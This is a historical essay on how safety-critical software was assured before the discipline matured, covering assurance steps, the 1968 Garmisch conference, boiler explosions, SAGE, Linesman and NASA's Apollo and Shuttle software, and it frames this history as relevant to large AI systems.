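# Assuring safety-critical software built ahead of its science: the record from 1951 to 2026 and what it implies for large AI systems

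## What safety-critical software has to show, and what a mature engineering discipline supplies

Safety-critical software is software whose failure could kill or injure people or do severe damage. It steers airliners, shuts down nuclear reactors, keeps trains apart and sets radiation doses in hospitals. The first large examples date from the 1950s, when the United States began to run its air defences by computer. Governments and companies kept ordering such programs before engineers had a settled theory of how to write them or show that they were safe. Some of these programs worked for decades, but others killed people. That record is now relevant to frontier models (the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time), because developers understand the inner workings of these models less well than the builders of any earlier safety-critical software understood their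 programs.

The buyer of safety-critical software needs both a working program and assurance, meaning the evidence and reasoning that justify confidence in the system's safety.

### An autopilot that holds altitude

Once switched on, an autopilot whose only job is to hold altitude must keep the aeroplane within, say, 100 feet of the chosen height. This is a requirement. A requirement states what the system must do, or must never do, in the world, but not how. A specification describes how the system is to work, for instance which sensors the program reads, how often, and how it turns an error in height into a movement of the tail surfaces. A hazard is a state of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. How serious that hazard is depends on conditions outside the software, since the crew has time to react at 35,000 feet but almost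 none at 300 feet.

Verification is checking that the software meets its specification and requirements. Validation is checking that the requirements are the right ones and cover the hazards. An autopilot that holds its altitude as specified can pass verification and still fly into a hillside if no requirement covers terrain.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, used an altitude-hold autopilot as an example when they set out the traditional engineering process in eight steps. Both have spent decades on the assurance of critical systems, and they wrote the list in order to measure AI safety frameworks against it (they found the frameworks well short). Slightly simplified, it runs:

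1. Environment. Engineers describe the world in which the system will work: the aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each kind fails, the other systems and people around it. Aircraft designers can assume a trained pilot, which helps a great deal.
2. System requirements. They state the effect that the autopilot must have on that world, such as holding height within a range.
3. Hazard analysis. They search for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm.
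4. Safety requirements. They write down constraints against those hazards and say how rare a failure must be. For the gravest failures in civil aviation, nobody should expect even one in the entire life of all aircraft of a type, and no single fault may cause one.
5. Requirements validation. They check that the safety requirements eliminate or mitigate every hazard. Remedies bring hazards of their own (a fire-suppression system in the electronics bay can itself fail), so the team goes round again until the list settles.
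6. Specification. They describe how the system will work. Anyone who notices a new danger at this stage sends it back to the systems engineers, and step 5 reopens.
7. Implementation and verification. Programmers write the code, and checkers establish that specification and code satisfy the safety requirements.
8. Assurance case. The team sets out why all of the above justifies the claim of safety, and an authority uses the argument to decide whether the aeroplane may enter service.

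The older and more common name for the document in step 8 is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting. Certification is the authority's formal approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because the hazards depend on the system the software runs in. For example, an altitude-hold program that could endanger an aeroplane is harmless in a simulator.

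The methods for Step 7 differ in strength. The strongest is formal verification, a mathematical proof that code or a design has a stated property. Testing, manual review and static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) are weaker, and engineers combine them. Independent verification means that the checkers did not write the software and do not report to those who did. All of this depends on configuration control, which records every version and requires approval for every change, because a test result is evidence only about the version tested. On big projects, the work is usually coordinated by a prime contractor, the firm that is responsible to the customer for the whole system and directs the subcontractors.

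Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, although the industry verifies software mostly through reviews, static analysis and tests, with very little formal proof. They trace the failures to step 5, and often through it to the four steps before. The claim depends somewhat on how investigators classify errors, because one investigator's coding error can be another's missing requirement. Still, spacecraft accidents show the same pattern. *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017) recounts the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose touchdown sensors were known to give a brief false signal as the landing legs unfolded. The software requirements did not mention this signal. The best guess is that the program treated it as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

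When no method gives engineers enough confidence in a complex component, they can put a guard beside it, a simple, strongly assured component that checks or stops the complex one. A guard for the autopilot might compare each pitch command with fixed limits and disconnect the autopilot when a command exceeds them. It needs no information about how the autopilot arrived at the command. Guards work where checking an answer is easier than producing it, and where a few outside measurements can show the limits of safe operation. Operators of a nuclear reactor, for example, can monitor it through pressures, temperatures, flows and nuclear activity without sensing the core in detail. But a guard adds hazards of its own, because it can fail or disconnect the autopilot at the worst moment. Engineers also have to know the limits of safe operation before a guard can enforce them, so a guard reduces reliance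 on step 7 but does not make hazard analysis any easier.

### What a bridge builder can rely on

The eight steps set out what engineers have to show, but do not supply the means of showing it. The older branches of engineering have much better means than software engineering does.

A bridge builder has a theory that predicts behaviour from a design. Given the drawings and the properties of the steel, she can calculate how far a span will sag under a load before anyone cuts metal. She also has safety margins. She designs for well over the greatest load she expects, and the surplus covers flaws in the material and errors in her sums. Her standards and codes store what earlier engineers learned from collapses. Finally, she has a training and a licence, and answers personally for the result. Leveson (1992), in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, noted that many US government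 standards required a licensed Professional Engineer in certain posts on critical projects, and that nothing similar existed for the software engineers on the same projects. (The quotations and figures from her paper here follow the reprint in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).)

Software lacked most of this, partly because the field was young and partly because software fails differently from physical parts. Physical parts wear out. A relay sticks or a bearing cracks, more or less at random and at a rate engineers can measure, so they install three of a part and use the majority result. Software faults are design faults, present from the first day, so three copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Leveson complained that aircraft makers had nevertheless adopted majority voting for software, using separately written versions instead of copies, without testing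 the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

The other difficulty is that programs do not behave smoothly. A beam that bears ten tonnes will bear nine. *Splitting the Difference* (Shapiro, 1997), a history of the field, explains that traditional engineering techniques suit systems that follow continuous functions, whereas software consists of discrete states and logic. Suppose an autopilot stores height in feet as a signed 16-bit number, a common format whose largest value is 32,767. The autopilot works at 32,700 feet for years. Then a gust lifts the aeroplane by 68 feet, the stored height wraps round to minus 32,768, and the program commands a violent climb. Thousands of earlier flights did not reveal the fault. Passing a test on one input is little evidence that the program will pass on the next, and the mathematics of how many passes would be enough is discouraging. It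 is also unclear what a safety margin would be for software, since nobody knows how to make a program twice as strong as it needs to be.

The contrast between software and mature engineering disciplines is one of degree, since bridges have also fallen because of design errors and computer chips are also discrete. Shapiro argues that the complexity of chips is highly patterned, so automated tools can handle it, while the complexity of software depends on whatever messy circumstances the program has to serve.

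### Garmisch, October 1968

By the late 1960s, people who built large programs knew that their field was not yet a mature engineering discipline. In October 1968 the NATO Science Committee brought more than fifty of them, from eleven countries, to Garmisch in Germany for a conference on "software engineering". The phrase was at least two years old, as Meyer (2013) found in *The origin of "software engineering"*, but few people used it. Naur and Randell (1969), in *Software Engineering*, their report on the conference, explained that the organisers chose it to provoke, because it implied that software ought to rest on the kind of theory and practical discipline that other engineers already had. Randell (2018), in *Fifty Years of Software Engineering*, wrote that the title described "a requirement rather than a reality".

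The participants broadly agreed that the field was rudimentary. One of them, Graham, compared their methods with those of the Wright brothers, who he said built the whole thing, pushed it off a cliff, let it crash and started over. Shapiro quotes Edward David of Bell Laboratories as saying that no theory let anyone calculate limits on the size, performance or complexity of software, and that often there was no way even to specify precisely what a program was supposed to do. David thought that estimates for jobs resembling earlier ones could come within 10 to 30 per cent, but that nobody could calculate the risks of novel ones. He and a colleague, Fraser, also warned that a malfunction in an advanced system "can be a matter of life and death".

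People disagreed about how bad things were. John Buxton told the meeting that 99 per cent of computers worked tolerably well. Ken Kolence disliked the word "crisis" and saw no trouble in payroll or sorting programs, only in certain large systems. Naur and Randell themselves warned readers that the discussions gave too little weight to the field's achievements. Hellige (2006) goes further and calls the crisis a greatly exaggerated diagnosis that the organisers presented along with their own remedy.

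That criticism seems fair for ordinary data processing, but it is weaker for critical systems, which tended to be the large, novel, one-off projects that worried Kolence and David. Demand for these systems was also immediate. Buxton pointed out that European air traffic was growing so fast that automated control had become a pressing need. Stanley Gill advised those in charge of large projects to avoid demands far beyond the state of the technology, unless they could tolerate the considerable risks.

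A second conference, in Rome in 1969, was supposed to supply the techniques, but *Dijkstra's Crisis*, a historian's account, says that it reached no consensus on what they were. Two lines of work did come out of the Garmisch conference. Randell recalls that the discussions there encouraged Edsger Dijkstra and others to look for ways of proving programs free from error. Randell himself turned to designing programs that people could usefully rely on even though bugs remained in them. Formal verification belongs to the first line, and guards fit with the second. In *Software Engineering—Missing in Action*, Parnas judged that researchers and practitioners had failed to create the discipline of software engineering.

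### Exploding boilers

Leveson cites high-pressure steam as a precedent for a technology that people used at scale before they understood it. James Watt ran his engines at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and opposed higher pressures because they made an explosion more likely. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines, and boilers began to burst. One exploded at Greenwich on 8 September 1803. According to a historian quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (Yodaiken, 2005), the boy who knew how to work the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve.

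The danger came from the boiler. Engineers quickly learned how steam acted in an engine's cylinder, but they knew little about how pressure built up in a boiler, what corrosion did to it, or why it burst. They added safety valves, and lead plugs that were supposed to melt when the boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising. Leveson says this was because the designers did not understand what they were protecting against and had wrongly assumed that operators would be careful. The operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices.

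The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 had killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. A British parliamentary committee had recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817, to no effect. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent six years on experiments, partly at the US government's expense, and its reports disproved several popular theories of why boilers exploded. In 1852 Congress passed an effective law, but it covered only steamboats, and other American boilers kept exploding. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States and 14 in Britain, which by then enforced high standards.

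Leveson compares computer hardware to a steam engine and software to its boiler. She argued that software engineers were inventing techniques much faster than they tested them, and that some authorities already required untested techniques. Her model was Elihu Thomson, who thought high-voltage electricity was dangerous and set about engineering it to be safe, rather than Watt, who had wanted to halt high-pressure steam. Thomson's example is a slightly awkward fit with her own account of steam engines, in which the safety devices failed for lack of theory, but she mainly took from him a preference for simple designs.

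Her chronology also supports a more hopeful reading than the one she stresses. Rules drawn from partial science, and enforced by an agency, saved lives before the full theory existed. By her account, the law of 1852 reduced steamboat accidents even though nobody understood the dynamics of steam generation until well after the middle of the century.

The comparison between boilers and software is weak in several ways. Boilers corroded, so an inspector could find a thin plate, and they were numerous and much alike, so a lesson from one applied to the next. A large program does not corrode, and it may not closely resemble any earlier program. Boilers also obeyed physical laws that engineers could discover. Leveson describes software as both a mathematical object and a human product, so a science of it would have to include how programmers think and err. Such a science may not predict as well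 as mechanics does.

Explosions were also public. In *A Fire Code for Software?*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2018) mentions a possible estimate of 200 people killed or permanently injured each year and remarks that such deaths go unnoticed unless they happen all at once. The figure is second-hand and rough, but the reaction of newspapers and legislators to burning steamboats supports the point about visibility. The most serious difference, which Leveson herself named, is that steam engineers had hundreds of explosions to learn from, while some of the systems now under computer control could do so much damage that even a few accidents would be too many.

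## Air-defence software in the United States and Britain, 1951–1974

SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was the computer network that the US Air Force built in the 1950s to find Soviet bombers and direct fighters and missiles against them. Linesman was the Royal Air Force's air-defence system for the 1970s. Both systems needed software to take in reports from many radars, track each aircraft and give officers a current picture of the sky. SAGE's main program went into service in 1958, about a year late. The first attempt at Linesman's software failed, and a team from a nuclear research laboratory had to rescue it.

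### Who built SAGE

After the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in August 1949, a committee under George Valley, a physics professor at MIT, proposed that radars should send digital data over telephone lines to a computer in each air-defence sector. In April 1951 MIT engineers used one radar and Whirlwind, their experimental computer, to direct a live interception. That year MIT set up what became Lincoln Laboratory to develop the idea, and the Air Force soon promised it whatever funding it needed. By September 1953 the laboratory was running the Cape Cod System, a small working version of the future network.

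Jacobs, an engineer at Lincoln who later took charge of the programming, described in *The SAGE Air Defense System* (1986) how the participants divided the work. Lincoln designed the system as a whole, wrote the first master program and installed it at the first three sites. IBM built the computers and wrote the programs that diagnosed their faults. Burroughs made the equipment that turned radar signals into data. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, kept the master schedule and, with Bell Laboratories, handled the acceptance tests and the evaluation. This gave SAGE some independent checking, but Bell's opinion carried so much weight that Lincoln's engineers sometimes worked on pleasing Bell instead of on the problem.

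No firm was prime contractor in the full sense. Lincoln had technical control but no legal authority over the other companies, so Jacobs ran an office that looked for problems between them, worked out solutions and then brought everybody together to agree, in what staff called "thousand-man meetings". Robert Everett, Jacobs's superior, thought the meetings worked because nobody else wanted responsibility for the whole system.

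MIT did not want to maintain the program for years afterwards, so the Air Force turned to the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in California that was already simulating air raids to train radar crews. RAND programmers helped Lincoln with the first version and took over from the fourth site onwards. The work soon outgrew the rest of RAND, which spun it off as the System Development Corporation (SDC), incorporated in 1956.

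RAND's other attraction was that it employed programmers, who were scarce. In *The System Builders*, a history that SDC published in 1981, Baum quotes the claim by SDC's first president, M. O. Kappler, that in 1955 RAND had over ten per cent of the talented programmers in the United States, "about twenty-five people". RAND's share depends on who counts as a programmer. It would be 2 per cent of the 1,200 listed in one industry reference, or an eighth of the 200 or so fully trained people in the expert consensus that Baum prefers. According to the book's jacket, SDC's 700 programmers outnumbered all rival staffs together in the mid-1950s, but Baum's text gives the figure of 700 for about 1958, after SDC had trained most of them. None of these figures is a share of the world's programmers, whom nobody seems to have counted.

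So the project trained its own programmers. More than 500 people took IBM's two-month course, which IBM had planned for about 210. Lincoln's managers had assumed that only engineers could become expert programmers, but engineers were scarce, so they also took mathematicians, psychologists and musicians. Jacobs was surprised that these recruits did about as well. SDC selected its trainees with psychological tests and added eight weeks of its own teaching. By Jacobs's account, programmers counted as "experienced" once they had finished a program. Many had written only one when they began supervising the next intake.

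### Benington's nine phases

Herbert Benington, who shared responsibility for the programming at Lincoln, described the method at a Navy symposium in June 1956. SAGE was still unannounced, so his paper, *Production of Large Computer Programs*, refers only to a large control system. His figures are estimates for a program of 100,000 instructions, based on the laboratory's experience.

| Phase | Pages of documents | Engineer-years | Computer hours |
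|---|---|---|---|
| Operational plan | 500 | ? | 0 |
| Operational specifications | 2,500 | 30 | 0 |
| Program specifications | 500 | 10 | 0 |
| Coding specifications | 5,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Coding | 3,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Parameter testing | 2,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Assembly testing | 1,500 | 30 | 2,000 |
| Shakedown | ? | ? | ? |
| System evaluation | ? | ? | ? |
| Total of the known figures | 15,000 | 130 | 3,000 |

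In the operational plan, the engineers and the eventual user together set out broad requirements for the whole system, including its human operators. The operational specifications then treated the computer and its program as a black box and defined which outputs should follow from which inputs. The program specifications divided the program into subprograms (80 in Benington's example, averaging 1,250 instructions) and shared tables of data, and allocated memory and machine time to each subprogram. The coding specifications described each subprogram so exactly that a reader could predict its output for any input. Coding should then have been mechanical translation, but programmers kept finding inconsistencies and had to go back and revise the specifications.

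Testing went in the opposite direction, from the parts to the whole. In parameter testing, a programmer ran one subprogram in a simulated environment and had to prove that it met its coding specification, not just that it did what its code said. In assembly testing, the team gradually joined the subprograms and checked the result against the program and operational specifications, first with simulated inputs and later with live data. Shakedown tested the complete program in its real surroundings, and evaluation of the whole system followed.

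Benington estimated the cost by doubling the 130 engineer-years to cover management and supporting programs, charging $15,000 per engineer-year, and adding computer time at $500 an hour. The total is $5.4 million, which he gave as about $5.5 million, or $55 per instruction. Most of his audience hoped to spend less than one dollar per instruction. Coding took less than a tenth of the engineers' time. The two kinds of testing he priced took well over a third, even without shakedown and evaluation, for which he gave no figures.

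The program would never meet all possible inputs in its lifetime, so he considered testing "sampling only" and did not claim that it could prove the program correct. Yet one error in 100,000 runs of the whole program could easily be intolerable. He advised engineers to test subprograms as thoroughly as they could. They should start assembly with simulated inputs, so that nobody would have to wonder whether the program or the machine was at fault, and build recording instruments into the program permanently. They should also keep every successful test repeatable for the program's whole life, because a tiny change could pass a limited test and still cause critical errors elsewhere.

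In traditional engineering terms, parameter and assembly testing are verification, and shakedown and evaluation come closest to validation. Benington was concerned with whether the program would work reliably, and none of the nine phases is a hazard analysis, which would examine how a working program might do harm, for instance by labelling an airliner hostile. In SAGE, the officers at the consoles made that kind of judgement.

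Published figures for the size of the SAGE software range from 100,000 instructions to over a million, mainly because people counted different things. Jacobs put the operational program at over 100,000. Baum gives 80,000 for the direction centres, which tracked aircraft and guided interceptors, 150,000 for two kinds of combat centre above them, and 870,000 for utility, support and training programs, or 1.1 million in all. Benington later recalled a total of nearly half a million. Baum's figure is probably higher because it includes the training programs and a type of centre that came later. Their proportions are closer than their totals. About a quarter of the instructions did air defence on Benington's count and about a fifth on Baum's, and the rest were used to build, test and support the air-defence programs.

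### The prototype

Benington republished the paper in 1983 with a foreword on what the original had left out. Lincoln's programmers had begun the big program only after they had an experimental one of 35,000 instructions, which performed all the basic functions of air defence on Whirlwind. Twenty people understood in detail what each of its modules did and how the modules fitted together. By the 1980s government buyers were demanding complete specifications before anyone wrote code, which Benington called "terribly misleading and dangerous". He compared it to specifying a rocket engine before measuring how liquid hydrogen burns.

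He also thought that Lincoln's biggest mistake was to jump from the prototype's 35,000 instructions to more than 100,000 on a new and much more powerful computer. If he could do it again, he wrote, he would build a framework with room for 250,000 instructions, move the old 35,000 across almost unchanged, and grow the system from there. He guessed that this would have halved the cost of the software. He made that estimate 27 years later, but other evidence supports his diagnosis. By Jacobs's account, Lincoln had to announce the year's delay in 1956. Soon afterwards, the detailed specifications showed that the program could not process the planned number of aircraft during one turn of a radar. The team made drastic cuts and dropped some functions entirely.

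The prototype's influence also had limits inside Lincoln. Robert Wieser, who ran the Cape Cod System, believed that the SAGE designers were ignoring its results because they were preoccupied with production and schedules. Everett answered that he would make any change that Wieser's group could make a substantial case for. The group lacked the staff to do so, and the design did not change. Still, SAGE's designers had a running system to argue about, and the later Safeguard missile-defence project also tested a prototype before deployment.

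### What SAGE demonstrated

The first direction centre opened at McGuire Air Force Base, New Jersey, in the summer of 1958. Installing the software there took 100 programmers. The next site needed 40, and later sites normally needed 15. Benington says that after the first delay, dozens of major modifications went into dozens of sites no more than several weeks late. SDC made changes on a parallel copy, never on the program in the field, and issued eight major versions between 1957 and 1962. Configuration control was imperfect, though. One field programmer complained to Baum that he would report errors and then receive a new tape with the same errors.

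Some faults appeared only at the sites. Shortly after McGuire opened, the tracking program was creating two or more tracks for a single aircraft, which Jacobs called a major design flaw. Engineers suspected that the system had the wrong position for one of the overlapping radars. In the Detroit sector, a radar on a high mountain pointed slightly downward, and the program failed badly because its mathematics assumed an upward angle. This was a mistaken assumption about the environment, which comparing the code with its specification would not have revealed.

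Each centre had two computers, so one could take over from the other. The designer of the switchover programs recalled that the system was available 98 per cent of the time, which was extraordinary for machines with 58,000 vacuum tubes. The remaining 2 per cent amounts to about a week a year out of service, though neighbouring centres could extend their coverage.

Evidence of how SAGE would perform in war came mostly from simulation. In June 1960, in an exercise called Desk Top III, some 15,000 American and Canadian personnel fought an imaginary attack by ballistic missiles and hundreds of bombers without any aircraft leaving the ground. SDC had prepared 400 films, thousands of maps and the tapes that put false targets on the radar screens. Baum reports that the attack saturated the equipment and communication lines, but doesn't say how many bombers the defenders would have stopped. The exercise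 shows that the Air Force could rehearse its whole command chain under heavy load. It is weaker evidence about the software, because SDC both maintained the SAGE programs and wrote the script. If SDC misunderstood what a raid would look like on radar, the same mistake could be in both the programs and the test.

An attacker can, for example, jam a radar by flooding it with noise, which corrupts the data before any computer receives it. A simulated raid tests the defence against this only if it models jamming correctly, and Baum's description of Desk Top III does not mention jamming. The exercise therefore cannot count as evidence that SAGE would have worked against a bomber force that jammed its radars.

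Ordinary air traffic tested the tracking every day, but no attack ever came, so nobody saw SAGE do the job the Air Force bought it for. Baum leaves open whether the system deterred anyone. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite in 1957, before the first SAGE site opened, and American planners began to worry more about missiles, which SAGE could not stop.

### Linesman

Britain's radars for Linesman were working by mid-1968. The computers that were to combine their data had been installed at West Drayton, near Heathrow airport, but had no usable software. The main account of what followed comes from a participant, Ian Pyle of the Atomic Energy Research Establishment at Harwell. The Official Secrets Act covered the project, and he could not publish his recollections until 2018.

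The Plessey Company, an electronics firm, was developing the system on a cost-plus contract, which paid its expenses and a fee. A government laboratory, the Royal Radar Establishment, was supposed to monitor the technical work. Plessey told a parliamentary committee that the software needed more than a quarter of a million words of program, and that nobody anywhere had experience of such a large real-time system for air defence. The second claim was wrong, since SAGE had been in service for nine years when Plessey asked software houses for help in 1967. But it may have been true of anyone Plessey could hire, because the company found no software house with relevant experience.

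Pyle's account suggests several causes for the failure. Plessey's programmers knew only sequential programming, in which one program runs from start to finish on one machine, while Linesman needed many tasks to run at once on ten or more linked computers. Their programming language had no features for this. The computers were specially designed and incompatible with any others, so Plessey could not reuse existing software. The five-inch-thick requirements document described what operators would see and press at their consoles but did not make clear what the system as a whole was for. Plessey had also started with the air-defence functions, before it had the software to run and connect the computers. The Royal Radar Establishment had given advice on the machines and the language but little on how to engineer the software, so in practice there was little independent checking.

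Harwell's staff also had experience of real-time work, having used computers to control experiments and collect data from them. They became advisers to the Royal Radar Establishment in 1968 and spent about a year finding more problems. The turning point was a review by Air Vice-Marshal Moulton, which Pyle describes in *Rescuing Linesman* (2023). One of Pyle's colleagues wanted to scrap the computers and buy from IBM. But Moulton took Pyle's advice to keep the machines and change the method, and he gave Harwell staff leading roles inside Plessey.

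Two men from Harwell and one from Plessey then wrote a Software Standard. (Pyle's recollections differ on whether this was in 1970 or 1971, but his surviving copy carries dates from July to November 1970.) For every item, from the whole system down to a single module, the standard required a document in seven parts:

1. what the item does and the resources it may use
2. the components that make it up
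3. how those components interact to produce the behaviour in part 1
4. the order in which to assemble them
5. the tests that will show the interactions and the behaviour are right
6. the results of the tests
7. the handover of the item to the next level up

Designers worked down through the levels and testers worked back up, much as in Benington's phases. Pyle attributes the ideas to experience at Harwell, systems theory and the report of the Garmisch conference, and he ordered fifty copies of the report for staff and managers. He does not mention SAGE, and the British team seems to have worked out for itself much of what Lincoln had presented in public in 1956.

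The new leaders also reversed the order of work. They built the tools for preparing programs first, then the software that ran the computers and handled their faults, and the air-defence functions last. They divided the software into seven "presystems", and managers counted each one as progress only once it ran on the real machines. Many Plessey programmers doubted that one computer could run several tasks at once until they saw the operating system do it, which Pyle calls a psychological turning point. The staff grew from 50 to 130, and Plessey handed the software to the Royal Air Force in July 1973.

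The rescue produced a system that the customer accepted, but there is little public evidence of how well it performed afterwards. Pyle treats the handover as the sign of success and says the project dropped out of the news because it was working, though a secret system can drop out of the news for other reasons. He concedes that Linesman never achieved its full range of functions, which he blames on the one-off computers and not the software. As late as April 1972, an MP asked whether Plessey had been unable to complete its part (Hansard, 1972).

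### Organisation or experience

Linesman offers fairly strong evidence that a change in organisation led to progress. It comes close to a natural experiment, because so much else stayed the same when Harwell took the lead. The computers did not change, most of the programmers still came from Plessey, and secrecy was as tight as before. Harwell's people had already spent a year or more as advisers, with their experience but without authority, and had mostly despaired. Progress came when they could decide the order of work and refuse documents that did not meet the standard.

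Experience still mattered, because somebody had to know what to organise. Plessey had managers and a contract, but nobody who had built a system in which many tasks ran together. At SAGE, only about twenty people who understood the prototype were needed to direct hundreds of novices within Benington's phases. When SAGE's leaders went beyond what the prototype had taught them, they lost a year and had to cut the system's capacity. The first combat centre was a simpler job, and its team, led by one of the original Whirlwind programmers, finished early and under budget.

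The main complication is that the US Air Force had promised Lincoln whatever money it needed, and organisation alone would not have produced the Cape Cod System. Most of the witnesses were also participants judging their own work. Benington, for example, attributed SAGE's relative success to the fact that "we were all engineers", although Jacobs had watched musicians learn to program about as well. Benington's explanation fits the people who ran the project better than those who wrote most of the code.

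Neither country passed on the lessons easily. The editor who introduced Benington's paper in 1983 wrote that much of what the SAGE team created "was forgotten and had to be relearned later by others". In Britain, secrecy kept the Software Standard from other projects, and the method spread only with the people who had used it. The Ministry of Defence gave the work on Linesman's successor to a different company, which ran into different problems. Pyle judged that it did not do significantly better.

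## NASA's onboard software from Apollo to the Space Shuttle, 1961–2011

NASA could retain its lessons more easily than the air forces because one agency bought the onboard software for a series of crewed spacecraft, and some of the same people supervised it from one to the next. Its first spacecraft computer flew in the two-man Gemini capsules in 1965 and 1966. Experts wrote the Gemini programs in machine-level code, with few documents and in whatever style suited them. The programs proved reliable, but they were small. Apollo showed that these practices would not work on a larger project, and NASA later organised the Space Shuttle's software in response to Apollo's problems.

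### Apollo's woven programs

On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to a moon landing. *MIT's Role in Project Apollo* (Johnson and Giller, 1971) records that the project's first major contract, for guidance and navigation, went to MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory 76 days later. Nobody could have written a full specification then, because NASA took another year to settle on a plan with two spacecraft that would meet in lunar orbit. Engineers were still designing the guidance equipment while programmers wrote the software to control it, according to *Celebrating Apollo's 50th Anniversary*, a history on BSSw, a website for scientific programmers.

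The command module, which stayed in orbit, and the lunar module, which landed, carried nearly identical computers with different programs (*Moonshot Computing*, American Scientist). Each computer had 36,864 words of read-only memory and 2,048 words of writable memory, with 16 bits per word (*Apollo guidance computer software development process*, 2025).

The read-only part was rope memory. IEEE Spectrum's *Software as Hardware* describes how factory workers, usually women, threaded wires by hand past thousands of magnetic rings. A ring stored a 1 if a wire passed through it and a 0 if not. Correcting one instruction meant remaking part of the memory, so MIT had to freeze each program well before launch. This was inconvenient, but it gave NASA a form of configuration control, because programmers could not make late changes and the program that flew was the one the testers had run.

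Astronauts could make small emergency changes in the other 2,048 words of memory. On Apollo 14, in 1971, a faulty switch kept sending the lunar module's computer a signal to abort the landing. An MIT programmer worked out keystrokes that would make the program ignore the switch, and the astronauts typed them in shortly before the descent.

By 1966 Apollo's onboard programs were late and too large for the memory. Programmers saved space with tricks that made the code hard to debug, and they abandoned some functions. Margaret Hamilton, who led the onboard software team, writes in *The Apollo On-Board Flight Software* (2019) that outsiders threw requirements "over the wall" and assumed that all the programs would somehow fit together. The computer also lacked floating-point arithmetic, so programmers had to choose a numerical range for every quantity and keep the ranges consistent by hand. This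 work took 30 per cent of the development effort, according to *Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988), a history that NASA commissioned.

Managers responded to the delay by adding programmers, which made it worse. Experienced people had to stop and teach the newcomers, and everyone had more colleagues to coordinate with. The software for tracking versions was also late, and the team began to take shortcuts in testing. On 27 January 1967, a fire during a launch-pad rehearsal killed three astronauts. NASA flew no crews for the next 21 months, and the software team used the time to catch up and improve its methods. The Apollo software that reached the moon benefited from this unplanned pause, so its success is not evidence that the original schedule could have worked.

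NASA tightened its control in the same period. It set up boards that had to approve every change to the onboard software, though it did not create the software development board until 1967, after the trouble. It also required formal reviews at fixed points, from design through to acceptance. A document called the Guidance System Operations Plan specified each flight program, and changes to the plan had to go through the same control procedure. Johnson and Giller list among NASA's controls the "Black Friday" meetings, where the two sides chose which functions to remove so that a program would fit.

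At MIT, each program had a caretaker called a rope mother, who read all its code from first draft to final test, looking for broken rules and for modules that did not fit together. Engineers elsewhere in the laboratory could submit code, but once they did, Hamilton's team owned it. The team issued a documented release every day, with the reason for each change. The software went through six formal levels of testing. Nobody could rehearse an actual moon landing, so the testers flew complete missions on simulators, some entirely digital and some with real spacecraft hardware and a person at the controls.

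Hamilton writes that no software errors were known to have occurred in flight on any Apollo mission. She is judging her own team's work, and the claim depends on what counts as a software error. On Apollo 8's return from the moon, Jim Lovell accidentally started the launch-pad program, and the computer lost track of the spacecraft's orientation. The code met its specification, which relied on astronauts never making that mistake.

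### How Apollo 11 landed with an overloaded computer

The lunar module's computer executed one instruction at a time but had many jobs during the descent, such as calculating the module's position, steering, setting the engine's thrust and updating the displays. As Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin descended on 20 July 1969, the computer raised five alarms that they did not recognise. Each meant that it had run out of room for new work, but the landing still succeeded.

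1. The programmers had given every job a priority in advance. A scheduling program always ran the most important job that was ready and set the others aside.
2. A job that was running or waiting held a small block of the changeable memory for its intermediate results. There was a fixed number of blocks.
3. The rendezvous radar, which the crew would need only for finding the command module again, was switched on. With its switch in the position that the checklist called for, its electronics sent the computer a stream of meaningless counts. The radar reported two angles, each at up to 6,400 counts a second, and every count used up one memory cycle of 11.7 millionths of a second. That comes to 0.15 seconds in every second.
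4. The main landing job started afresh every two seconds. With 15 per cent of its time gone, the computer sometimes failed to finish one round before the next began, and the unfinished round kept its block of memory.
5. When the scheduler needed a block and found none free, it raised an alarm, numbered 1202 or 1201 according to the kind of block, and restarted the software.
6. The restart threw away every job, which freed all the blocks. It then revived only the jobs that had recorded a safe point from which to resume. Steering and engine control had done so. Less important work, such as a display that Aldrin had requested, had not.

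The computer thus dropped its backlog and went on flying the spacecraft almost without interruption. MIT had designed restarts mainly for hardware trouble such as a brief loss of power, but they turned out to clear an overload too. *Hugh Blair-Smith's Annotations to Eldon Hall's Journey to the Moon* gives the load as exactly 15 per cent, correcting a published estimate of about 10 per cent.

Someone still had to decide whether to continue the landing. In Houston, the engineer John Garman had a handwritten list of the computer's alarms, which he had made after flight controllers unnecessarily called off a landing in a rehearsal. He advised that this alarm was tolerable as long as it was not continuous.

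In Hamilton's slightly different account, the radar switch was in the wrong position and the alarm display reminded the astronauts to put it back. But the display gave them only a number, and Armstrong had to ask Houston what it meant. Engineers traced the overload to the radar only after the landing. The design is arguably more impressive for having coped before anyone knew the cause, which was a gap in the specifications. The radar and the computer used electrical signals of the same frequency, but no document required the signals to be in step. The mistake concerned the equipment around the computer rather than the code, as with the SAGE radar that pointed downward from its mountain.

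### A separate contract for the Shuttle's software

The Shuttle relied on software much more than Apollo did. Its computers had to interpret every movement of the stick, because no cable or rod connected the pilot's controls to the rudder or the other moving surfaces. The computers also managed the engines, life support and payloads. NASA planned to put two astronauts on the first orbital flight.

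Rockwell International won the contract for the Shuttle orbiter and expected to hire IBM for both the computers and the software. To Rockwell's dismay, NASA removed the software from that contract and, on 10 March 1973, gave IBM a separate one for it, which the Johnson Space Center in Houston supervised directly. Rockwell still bought the computers from IBM as planned.

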